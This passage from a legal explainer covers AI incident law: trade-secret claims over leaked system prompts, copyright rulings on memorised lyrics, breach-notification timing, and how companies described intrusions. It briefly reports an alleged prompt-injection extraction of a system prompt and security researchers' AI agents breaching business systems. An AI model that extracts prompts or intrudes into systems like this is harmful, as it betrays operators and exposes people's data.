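The retailer has no statutory duty to tell anyone when its own refund rules leak, but it may have agreed to by contract. A confidentiality agreement with the cushion supplier could cover the memo about weak seams and may entitle the supplier to prompt notice. Contracts can also set shorter deadlines than the GDPR. If the retailer sells its assistant to other shops, it might have promised to tell them within 24 hours if their documents leak. It would also be their processor for any customer details in those documents.

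A company can try to claim a leaked prompt as a trade secret. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because it is secret. The owner must also show that the other side obtained, disclosed or used it wrongfully. A developer that publishes its prompt can't meet the first condition. A defendant can also cite OWASP's advice to treat every prompt as discoverable to argue that nobody in the industry expects a prompt to stay secret.

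Reverse engineering isn't improper under the Act, so a rival that works out the retailer's refund limit by asking ordinary questions may have done nothing wrong, unless the website's terms validly forbid it. EU law similarly allows people to observe and test a publicly released product. A trade-secret claim therefore depends heavily on whether someone reconstructed the prompt or extracted it verbatim.

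In 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's medical identification number to get access and then used prompt injection to obtain the system prompt. These are one side's allegations. An older case is a firmer guide because an appeals court decided it.

In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website where any visitor could request one. In 2020 the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit held that public access to individual quotes didn't by itself make it lawful to take so many, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated a trade secret. The case concerned a database of insurance rates, not a prompt. It may be more useful to a provider whose model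 somebody has copied, because function extraction also involves collecting a huge number of individually harmless answers.

A company that hopes to bring such a claim should be careful about what its notices disclose. It can tell a customer which version of the prompt leaked and when, without attaching the text. It should also ask websites to remove posted copies, since doing nothing for six months will make it harder to show that it took reasonable measures.

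### Memorised copyrighted text

No breach notification law requires a provider to tell novelists that its model can reproduce their books. They usually find out by testing the model, and their lawyers then write to the provider. Under the copyright chapter of the EU's code of practice, signatories agree to name a contact for complaints and to reduce the risk of infringing outputs.

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI had argued that its models contain learned patterns rather than copies, and that users are responsible for the outputs they prompt. The court rejected both arguments. It found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the outputs to match them by coincidence, and that memorising them in the weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It held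 that the German exception for text and data mining covers copies that developers make to analyse texts, but not lasting copies in a model. It also held OpenAI liable for the outputs, because simple prompts had been enough to produce them.

GEMA largely won its claims for an injunction, information about the use of the lyrics, and damages. The order to provide information is the closest thing to a notification duty in this area, and it came only after a lawsuit. The ruling wasn't final when the court issued it.

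A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" because they neither stored nor reproduced Getty's photographs. The two courts applied different laws, and the London court also proceeded on the basis that the weights contained no copies, whereas the Munich court had been shown matching lyrics. A provider therefore can't rely on the London ruling if its own tests show that its model reproduces a protected text.

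In December 2025, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles training datasets, for downloading one of his pictures. The court accepted that the mining exceptions covered the download. The ruling is consistent with the Munich decision, because a developer may be entitled to copy a work into a training set and still be liable if the model memorises it. This is another reason for an incident record to list stored files and memorised text separately.

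The Munich decision doesn't settle the dispute about personal data. Its finding that a training text can survive in the weights is relevant to both copyright and data protection, but the copyright question is whether there is a copy, while the GDPR covers only information that relates to an identifiable person.

### Notifying before the classification is final

A controller can meet the deadline without a complete account, because Article 33 allows it to supply information in phases. The EDPB's guidelines confirm that nobody will be penalised for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. The first report should list each asset as exposed, not exposed or not yet determined, with the reason for each.

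| Time | What the retailer knows | What it tells the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00 on Friday | The assistant showed one customer's number to a stranger, and a delivery note contains the number | One person affected so far, retrieval store probably exposed, training data not yet determined |
| The following week | Three unauthorised sessions retrieved 240 passages, of which 70 appeared in answers | Both counts, with the number of people named in each group |
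| After testing the model | The fine-tuned model can reproduce the number without retrieval | The model has memorised the number, and the log search has or hasn't found other disclosures |

The retailer shouldn't wait until the last row is complete before writing to customers. The people named in the 70 passages can protect themselves only if they are told, and a memorisation test won't change what a stranger has already read.

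In June, the EDPB (2026) adopted a common notification form with predefined options. It opened the form to consultation until 5 August and planned to decide afterwards when national authorities would start using it. Such options are convenient for ordinary breaches but may not cover text that a model has memorised, which a company will probably have to explain in its own words.

A public statement can also be provisional. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that an outside group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic replied that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment (Fortune, 2026). It named the model and the suspected route but neither confirmed nor denied the access. This was reasonable for a first day, but Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access, and Anthropic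 did not say in its statement whether it had cut the group off.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said had not been reached

OpenAI, in its statement of 30 September 2026, and Anthropic, in its response to an intrusion in October, tried to reassure customers by listing what the outsiders had not done or reached.

In October, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, reported that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, reports that the agents exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic used. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, writes that the systems were for sales, human resources and IT, and that Anthropic confirmed limited access.

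| | OpenAI, on the July campaign | Anthropic, on Cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders obtained | Hidden reasoning in readable form | Some business data, including pay and job-offer details and internal messages |
| What the company ruled out | Broken encryption, a compromised database, direct access to stored conversations | Access to customers' conversations with Claude, source code and model weights |
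| What remained open | Whose context the reasoning contained, and whether anyone trained a copy | What the internal messages quoted |

Anthropic's list is easier to use because it names assets. A customer can see immediately whether the intrusion reached the conversations that contain the customer's system prompt and retrieved documents. OpenAI mostly ruled out methods of attack, so a customer who reads that nobody compromised a database still has to work out whether a confidential passage could have leaked through the reasoning.

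AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary, adds that Anthropic's monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed the access the same day. For anyone deciding whom to notify, the pay and job-offer details matter more than the weights because they are personal data, and the duty to report their exposure doesn't depend on whether the model was safe.

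Internal messages are also hard to classify, because engineers may paste a customer's prompt or part of a conversation into a chat while they fix a problem. A company could therefore have exposed a few customer conversations even if nobody entered the system where it stores them. To find out, it would need to search the messages that the agents read.

A company's denial that an incident exposed data is more convincing when the company explains why. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models may have reached the internet during some cybersecurity tests. It stated that the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. An outside auditor could check that separation. Saying only "We found no evidence of access" is less convincing, and hardly convincing at all if the company kept no logs.

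The label a company gives an incident can also mislead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Leak Did Not Expose Customer Data* reports that when Anthropic accidentally published some of Claude Code's source code in April 2026, it called the event a packaging issue caused by human error and "not a security breach". The company also said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, which is the statement that matters for notification. If the release had contained customers' names, the mistake could still have been a personal data breach under the GDPR.

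The retailer could keep its own statement to customers short. It could say that its assistant showed parts of some delivery notes to people who weren't entitled to see them, give the range of dates when this happened, and say that it has cut off the assistant's access to those records. It should add that it is still testing whether the model has memorised details from old support chats, and say when it will publish the result.
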